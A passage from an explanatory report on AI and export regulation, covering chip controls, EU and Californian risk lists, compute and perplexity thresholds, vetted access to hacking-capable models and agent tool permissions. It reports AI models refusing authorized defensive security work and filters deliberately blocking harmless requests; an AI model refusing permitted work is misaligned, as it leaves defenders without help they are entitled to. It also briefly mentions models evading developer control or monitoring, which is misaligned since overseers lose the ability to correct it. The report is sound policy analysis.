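Chinese companies could avoid the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary or renting them in another country. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that the license requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The November 2026 rule then addressed renting by requiring a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

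The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. BIS adds up the chips in data centers that operate as a linked whole, which addresses the clustering problem that undermined the old computer limits. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected data centers, but chips that can't exchange data quickly are much less useful for training a large model.

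The November rule also has a firmer legal footing than the June order. Its main license requirement applies to exporting the chips, so BIS did not have to claim that renting out computing power is itself an export. The rule comes closer to regulating the rental service when data centers already have such customers, because those data centers must get a license within 90 days to keep serving them or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about these existing arrangements contestable, and advises companies to consider commenting on the 12-million limit and on how BIS counts linked sites. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

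## Can an AI law work from a list of dangerous capabilities or uses?

The June order stopped Anthropic from offering two products. Most AI laws are milder and require developers to test their models, publish how they manage risks and report serious incidents. These laws still have to specify who owes these duties and for what, and they mostly use lists to do it. A list can name uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, or dangerous capabilities and risks, such as help with making biological weapons. A threshold, usually an amount of training compute, often determines which models the rules cover.

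### The EU's list of uses

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as "social scoring", and sets strict requirements for others that it calls high-risk. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III lists the rest by use, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under employment, for example, it lists software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The provider of such software must manage its risks, check the training data, keep logs, let people oversee the system and write technical documentation.

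A list of uses avoids part of the difficulty with the interpreter. It only requires deciding whether someone is selling a language model to rank job applicants, not whether the model is dangerous in itself. The provider can answer that before the sale, because the law goes by the "intended purpose" stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

The approach works less well for products with no particular purpose. Suppose a company sells a general chatbot under terms that forbid using it in hiring, and a small employer uses it to rank 400 applicants anyway. The employer has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the law treats the employer as the provider. The employer must now produce technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. Normally the original developer would have to help, but the act lifts that duty if the developer clearly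 ruled out high-risk uses. The law covers the harmful use, which a control list could not have done, but it places the duties on the party least able to carry them out.

Annex III also exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts applications into folders by job title might qualify, but not if it profiles the applicants.

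The European Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding a new area requires changing the law. None of the eight areas obviously includes companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, so the Commission probably could not add them however strong the evidence of harm became.

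In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The later dates in the table come from *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. ComplexDiscovery notes that the amendments left the AI Office's August 2026 enforcement date unchanged.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
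| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the EU's AI Office |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

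The Commission published its first draft of Annex III in April 2021, so more than six and a half years will have passed before the requirements apply. Except for systems used by public authorities, those already on the market by then will be covered only if they are substantially modified. Orrick attributes the delay partly to technical standards. Legislators can list a use such as "evaluating candidates" in a sentence, but engineers also need to know what data or oversight is adequate for it.

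The bans that took effect on December 2 cover systems designed to produce the forbidden images, and also systems that foreseeably and reproducibly do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. Without the safeguards test, the bans would not have covered ordinary image generators, much as a design test excluded MSAB's phone-extraction tools from the EU rule on unlisted surveillance technology. The safeguards test is workable here because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for these images, so a filter that blocks them does little to hinder honest users.

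### A chapter for models without a purpose

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. It borrowed from product-safety law, which assumes that a manufacturer knows what a product is for. That assumption did not fit a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which could already draft letters and write code. The developer could stay outside the high-risk rules by not naming a risky purpose, while companies that built products on the model would have duties they could not meet without information from the developer.

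Member states' governments proposed rules for general-purpose systems during 2022. ChatGPT's release that November made the gap obvious to many more people. In 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of large models, and the final agreement that December put them in a separate chapter. Because of later postponements, these duties now apply 28 months before the list that was supposed to be the core of the act.

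Every provider covered by the chapter must document its model and have a policy on copyright, though the requirements are somewhat lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act defines systemic risk by the possible effects of a model's capabilities on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broad, like the general-purpose criterion in the chemical weapons ban, but it triggers an assessment rather than a prohibition.

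### Which risks are on the lists?

A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, makes this open definition more specific. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks by working through the act's broad categories.

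California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the amount of harm and how the harm comes about. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

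These conditions leave out some harms that most people would call catastrophic. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the second route does not apply because the model had human oversight. The other routes do not apply either. If a model runs scams by itself and takes $1,000 from each of two million people, for a total of $2 billion, the developer could argue that there were two million incidents rather than one.

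Legislators narrowed the bill's text as they revised it, according to an official analysis by the California State Assembly. They merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also exempted information that a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source, similar to the exemption for published technology in export law. The exemption is easier to apply here than in export law because a developer considers it when assessing a model, not each time the model answers a question.

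New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments aligned most of its definitions with California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the New York and California laws with a similar one in Illinois and describes all three as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

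AI companies drew up their own lists before any of these laws existed. In a typical framework, the company names a few capabilities, describes the level at which each becomes dangerous, and says what safeguards it will have in place when a model reaches that level. The table gives the date of each company's framework.

| Rules | What they list | Duty or process for unlisted risks |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Yes. Signatories must look for other systemic risks |
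| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm by one of three routes | No |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | No |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Yes. OpenAI studies further "research categories" and can promote them to the main list |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | In part. The company reviews the framework regularly and can add capabilities |
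| Anthropic (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research; sabotage by models | In part. The company can add capabilities and reports regularly on overall risk |

All six sets of rules include biological weapons, but they differ on persuasion. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025, then took it off its main list, saying other policies would deal with it. Three months later the EU code included manipulation as one of its four named risks, and Google DeepMind added it that September. The evidence about AI and persuasion changed little in those five months, and the lists differed because the companies and the code's drafters had different ideas of what such a list is for.

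OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about this. To be on its main list, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Requiring measurability is sensible for a list of things to measure, but it means a risk can stay off the main list because nobody yet knows how to test for it.

SB 53 gives the companies' lists legal force. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. This lets companies change their tests as the technology changes, without waiting for legislators. It also gives them a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking any commitment they include in the framework.

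### What the compute thresholds miss

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or reach justify it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use 10^26, the same figure as entry 4E091, and have no procedure for exceptions. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

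Compute limits are easy to apply, and a university laboratory or small company can quickly tell that it is far below them. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits the two figures with giving SB 53 a clear scope but says the law's definition of a frontier model needs work.

The public can't check a developer's own figure for training compute, though. Developers usually keep it secret, so outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, time and cost. The best public count in June 2025, which relied on such estimates, listed more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Only a few of those seemed to exceed 10^26, and both totals have surely grown since.

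On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). This showed how far off such estimates could be. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes the further training after a model has learned to predict text, so the counting method does not explain the low totals. A commenter there guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed the 10^26 limit.

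If so, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" under SB 53, since training one model above 10^26 is enough. But the law requires a public report before release only for models above that limit. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not need one, although some were among the best in the world. McCandlish says that relying on the 10^26 figure also left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 for large developers, even though McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This gives Anthropic some credibility, although it can't see its competitors' figures either.

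The old computer limits caught more and more ordinary machines, but a compute threshold can also miss a growing number of capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. A model with that ability would then be below even the EU's limit.

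A modest number of operations used for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length before it answers, can also improve a model far more than the same number used for ordinary training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Models for designing proteins or genomes raise a separate problem because they can matter for biological weapons even when trained with well under 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the current thresholds is set specifically for such models.

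Correcting a threshold is easier in the EU, where the Commission can amend it directly. An early version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general power to adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and told the state's technology department to make yearly recommendations instead, the first due by January 1, 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the aim is to keep the law focused on developers who are actually at the frontier. The review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state doesn't regularly reconsider which dangers the law covers.

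### Would perplexity be a better number?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that might avoid some of these problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token at each step. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

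Pachocki argues that most new abilities appear as a by-product of better prediction. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities as loss falls to around 0.68 to 0.70 on its own scale, but Pachocki does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A list of capabilities works only if someone has foreseen what to put on it. Under his proposal, developers would therefore agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI gets and to have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

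The proposal drew some praise from outside the company. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, according to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Another METR employee, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute alone. Developers can't use better methods to avoid a perplexity limit, as they can with a compute limit, because any gain in prediction changes the score.

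Loss is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses are 0.92 and 0.67, and the second appears to have passed OpenAI's 0.68 mark. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, if every company used the same test passages and none had trained on them.

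Anthropic raised the more fundamental objection on December 4. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed shared measures, but objected that loss reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. Faisal (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

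| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was clearly more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140. OpenAI's curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

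Loss is also easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss gets worse without making the model worse. Limiting the first stage of training would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

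Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models. If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into improvements the cap didn't restrict.

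The two companies' positions are closer than they seem in this exchange, since Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements." Kaplan suggests three: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would have ranked o3 correctly. But a capability score is an average over tests that somebody chose, so it still depends on foreseeing what matters, the problem perplexity was meant to avoid.

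### How much harm does a bad list do?

Annex III, SB 53 and the compute thresholds all misclassify some cases, just as the 2013 entries did. The damage depends on what the rules require of someone covered by mistake. Under BIS's 2015 proposal, a researcher with a harmless exploit would have had to wait for a license for each colleague abroad. A developer covered by SB 53 whose model turns out to be harmless has spent money on tests and published a document, but it does this once per model, however many customers it has, and can sell the product in the meantime.

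A list that triggers only testing can reasonably include unlikely risks. Suppose a test costs $500,000, and a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm. If the test gives the developer an even chance of preventing that harm, it saves an expected $500,000, which covers its cost even though the harm will almost certainly never happen. A license requirement for the same risk would be much harder to justify, because it would delay every harmless use while officials decided whether to grant the license.

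Another difference is that SB 53's strictest duties apply to a few firms with large legal departments, whereas the 2013 entries affected graduate students and self-taught researchers.

This comparison is less favorable for Annex III, because an employer or software company it covers must meet the requirements before using or selling the system, which is closer to a license than to a report. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks works much like License Exception ACE. Disclosure rules can also grow stricter. In November 2026 California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If a state later makes release conditional on the results, definitions written for a reporting law will determine who may sell a model.

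Omissions can be worse in a testing list than in an export list. A valve missing from an export list is still a familiar object, and officials can find out what it does if they become worried. But if developers aren't told to test for a capability, there may be no test results for it, and the public may take their absence as reassurance. A developer's report of good results on four listed risks will look complete, even though it doesn't cover a fifth risk that the list left out.

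The EU code's duty to search for other risks is the best answer so far, though a company could formally satisfy it with a few paragraphs about dangers it considers remote. Incident reports also help if the law defines incidents by their results. The EU's broad duty to report serious incidents can reveal an unforeseen danger after the first accident. SB 53 mostly limits incident reports to catastrophic risk or to deaths and injuries, so a warning sign of an unlisted danger could go unreported.

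Perplexity may be more useful as a trigger for testing than as a cap. If it dropped sharply, a developer and its regulator would know that the model is likely to have new abilities, but not which ones. The drop could trigger a broad search that goes beyond the usual tests. Developers would also have less reason to manipulate the score if a low one led only to more testing. A perplexity trigger would still miss models like o3, which improved with almost no change in loss, so a capability score would have to serve as a second trigger. Someone independent would need to check both scores, and Kaplan has proposed placing outside auditors inside AI companies to do that.

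## Do limits on AI hacking skills burden defenders?

AI laws mostly make developers test for dangerous capabilities. The largest AI companies have gone further on hacking by making their models refuse many security requests, or answer them only for customers the company has checked. Security workers have objected for much the same reasons as in 2015.

### One skill, two purposes

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw in a program, and then usually have to trigger it to show that it is real. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker writes a reliable exploit. The patch also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic's security team gave Mythos Preview, the first of the company's restricted models, only the public description of a known flaw and its patch. The model built working exploits for Linux in under a day each, for a few thousand dollars or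 less, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A rule that tells a model to refuse certain tasks therefore has the same problem as the 2013 entries. If the model won't look for flaws, it is of little use to people who repair software. If it finds flaws but won't write exploits, it still gives attackers a good start, and penetration testers don't get the working exploits they need.

A company that runs its own model has one advantage over the exporter of an interpreter, because it sees each instruction as the user gives it. But it can rarely tell the purpose from the instruction alone. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could be routine testing or the start of a break-in. The framework scores requests on five properties: contribution to an attack,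 offensive risk, benefit to defenders, how often legitimate users make similar requests, and technical complexity. This is more flexible than a list of forbidden tasks, but a defender and an attacker who send the same request still get the same score.

### Filters, weaker versions and vetted access

Anthropic's classifiers block some activities that have almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Blocking these puts little burden on defenders, for the same reason that a closed list works for nerve agents. Most of the burden comes from ambiguous requests and from what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", which means deliberately blocking some requests that the company knows are probably harmless. A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through, and someone who gets just past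 the filter may still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

These safeguards can be the only difference between the public and restricted versions of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like their predecessors, are the same underlying model. Only vetted organizations and individuals can use Mythos 5.2.

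Anthropic first offered Mythos to vetted users in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

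OpenAI had already started a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added higher tiers for people who prove they work in cyber defense (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). SecurityBrief reported that the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the top tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work. A company that applies must describe how it will use the program, and its answers become part of its contract with OpenAI.

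Since August, Anthropic has also tried restricting what users receive (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Business customers can have Mythos scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. They can't give the model other instructions, so the product suits a company that wants its software checked but not a researcher who needs to follow up an odd result.

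### Who qualifies?

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access as of early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
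| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For the Red Team tier, it must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use.

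A testing firm then needs a public credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the CVE catalog, the standard public list of software flaws. A small firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Approval covers only the firm's own systems. To work for clients, which is its whole business, the firm needs a second approval for each service.

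These checks favor established companies. A self-taught researcher, however skilled, can join the Defense tier but can't get the access meant for developing exploits. A new firm with one employee and no public record can't get that access either. Universities may apply as organizations, but the Red Team evidence requirements describe only companies' in-house teams, testing firms and government teams. A laboratory like Bratus's, which studies exploits to design defenses, doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

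Anthropic also considers where applicants are and whom they serve. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed the legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel access. Anthropic said it would be more cautious toward organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable and resemble the reasons behind the country groups in License Exception ACE. But applicants have to guess which countries concern Anthropic, whereas exporters can look up the countries named in ACE.

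### How often do models refuse legitimate work?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement. It analyzed 2,390 requests for authorized defensive work from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. The rates were 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for the open-weight model Llama 3.3.

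The models most often refused requests for system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 43.8 percent of these requests, 34.3 percent of those for malware analysis and none of those for log analysis. They also refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the others. These rates imply that only about 5 percent of requests contained such words, so roughly seven in eight refusals had some other cause. Campbell and colleagues found that the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better than a few alarming words did.

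Students who said they were authorized had a refusal rate of 21.8 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for those who didn't. The higher rate is understandable because a model cannot check the claim, and attackers make it too. This is a good reason to verify people outside the conversation.

The study is a limited guide to the present because its three models date from 2024, before Anthropic's current classifiers and verification program. The researchers detected refusals by matching patterns in the text and counted vague advice as a refusal, so the 12.2 percent figure includes some answers that were unhelpful rather than withheld.

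Figures for newer models are much less informative. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards sent users to a weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. But that is a share of all sessions, and most people don't use Fable for security. If 3 percent of sessions involved security work, the safeguards could redirect every one of them and still affect under 5 percent of all sessions.

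An informal test by seconds0 found that Fable 5 blocked none of 15 harmless exam questions on computer security, though it blocked many on biology. A filter that wrongly blocked one question in ten would still block none of 15 about a fifth of the time. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for a security team's daily work.

### Complaints and changes

Individual reports show what kinds of work the filters interrupt, but not how often. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026) describes how the filter blocked a question to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new configuration options in git, a program that tracks changes to code. AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude Code refused its request to explain how a worm stole credentials, even though Claude Code was one of the worm's targets. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported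 that another user, Tim Becker, could not resume several sessions of exploit development. This last case is less clearly a mistake, since the filters are meant to restrict exploit development.

Some people could not apply for an exemption. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user said that Anthropic's form sent Cursor customers back to Cursor, which had no way to apply. Cursor replied that it was working on one and would offer it to enterprise teams first.

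Anthropic has not disputed that its filters make mistakes. When Fable 5 came out, Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, acknowledged that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, gave no rates but reported fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and more than a smaller model, Opus 5.

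The verification program has also grown. It had one level of access until October and did not include Mythos models. By December, third-party platforms could offer the first two tiers, and security companies could apply to build some defensive products on the models. These changes address several of the complaints, but Anthropic had planned to widen access from the start, so it is hard to say how much the complaints influenced them. Approved users still run into some mistaken blocks.

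### What do the restrictions prevent?

Attackers can do serious damage with the restricted models. By June 2026, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). An attacker with the same access could have found many of them too. When Anthropic announced the restriction, the independent developer Willison (2026) supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

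SC Media reported that in Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody was trying to evade them. That protection is useful against careless or unskilled users, who may not try hard to get around it.

But attackers can choose other models. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, was competitive with the leading closed models of the time on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Later in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that open models could soon match Mythos and OpenAI's restricted model, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Anthropic predicted in June that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months.

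On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined frameworks built for penetration testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to commercial models. The frameworks worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

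Both sides can cite this report. Critics can say that the filters hinder law-abiding defenders while criminals use open models, and the resellers show that checking account holders doesn't fully control who uses a model. Supporters can say that the attacks were unoriginal because the best models were out of reach. The NCSC's account fits either explanation, since attackers may not need a better model while so many organizations neglect basic security.

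If the supporters are right, the restrictions mainly delay the spread of hacking skills, as the old limits on supercomputers delayed the spread of computing power. The delay may be short. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC reported on December 1 that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. Skills also spread quickly among one company's models. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known flaws, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3 percent and the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent, so a rule that named only Mythos models would already have missed the more capable model on this test.

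The delay helps most if defenders use it to fix flaws, which requires giving many of them access. A narrow program protects its members' own software and the widely used programs they maintain. It does less for a hospital that runs unusual equipment from a small manufacturer.

### Should a company decide who is a defender?

Like the export exemptions of 2017 and 2021, vetted access depends on the user and the purpose. The main difference is that the 2017 exemption requires no application. It lets a researcher explain a flaw to the people who will fix it, but under Anthropic's program, the model may refuse to help confirm that flaw until the company has approved the researcher.

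Letting a company do the judging has real advantages. It can decide in two days, while export licenses can take weeks. It also sees what people do after approval, because the program normally requires them to let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring, and it can withdraw access from someone who misuses it. An exporter who ships a penetration-testing framework usually doesn't learn how it is used afterward. Applicants refused by one company can still try a competitor or an open model, because the refusal is not a legal ban.

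That last reason is weaker when only one or two companies have the best models. Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as cybersecurity's "kingmakers" and reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who gets access, because it sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, while deciding which other security companies may build products on the same model. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether that policy reflects caution or a wish to limit competition.

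Monitoring burdens defenders too. By default, Anthropic stores conversations with the model for 30 days, and a testing firm's conversations may describe flaws that its client hasn't fixed yet. Some clients won't allow Anthropic to store this information. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in their own cloud storage.

Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. The program's terms let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The Ninth Circuit panel criticized export officials for having similar discretion, although constitutional limits on the government don't normally bind a private company.

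Letting officials decide would not necessarily help defenders. The June 2026 directive took Fable 5 away from defenders along with everyone else, a harm that Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out at the time in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. The US government already helps review applications for the Specialized tier, so the choice isn't purely between company and government control.

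Companies could keep making the first decision on each applicant if outsiders could check it. They could publish how many applicants they refuse and why, and let an independent body hear appeals. Campbell and colleagues recommend measuring how often models refuse legitimate, authorized requests, in addition to the usual tests of whether they refuse harmful ones. Repeating their study on current models, with and without vetted access, would show how much of the burden the verification programs have removed.

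## Does limiting an agent's tools limit what it can do?

Vetted access restricts who may use a model. A company that deploys a model as an agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, can also restrict what the model can act on. It usually starts with tool permissions, which determine the programs, data or services the agent may use. These permissions resemble a small control list and have the same weakness. They work well for tools that do one fixed thing but badly for tools that can do almost anything.

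### How an agent uses a tool

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a set format that names a tool, such as "read file", and gives the details the tool needs, such as the file's name. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is finished.

The software around the model runs every tool, so it can refuse a request no matter what the model writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends that developers treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program, and check every request in software outside the model.

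Operators limit agents in four main ways and often combine them. They can list the tools an agent may use or the tools it may not use. A tool that nobody anticipated is blocked by a list of allowed tools but not by a list of forbidden ones. Operators can also require a person's approval for certain steps, give the agent limited credentials (the passwords or digital keys that open other services), or run it in a sandbox where it can reach only some files and networks.

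An agent's credentials can matter more than its list of tools. Suppose an agent has to find a free hour in someone's calendar. A good credential would let it read only that calendar and would expire the same afternoon. But according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, people commonly share their own login with an agent, or give it a long-lived key that works for anyone who holds it. With the login, the agent can do whatever its user can, and the service may be unable to tell which of them acted.

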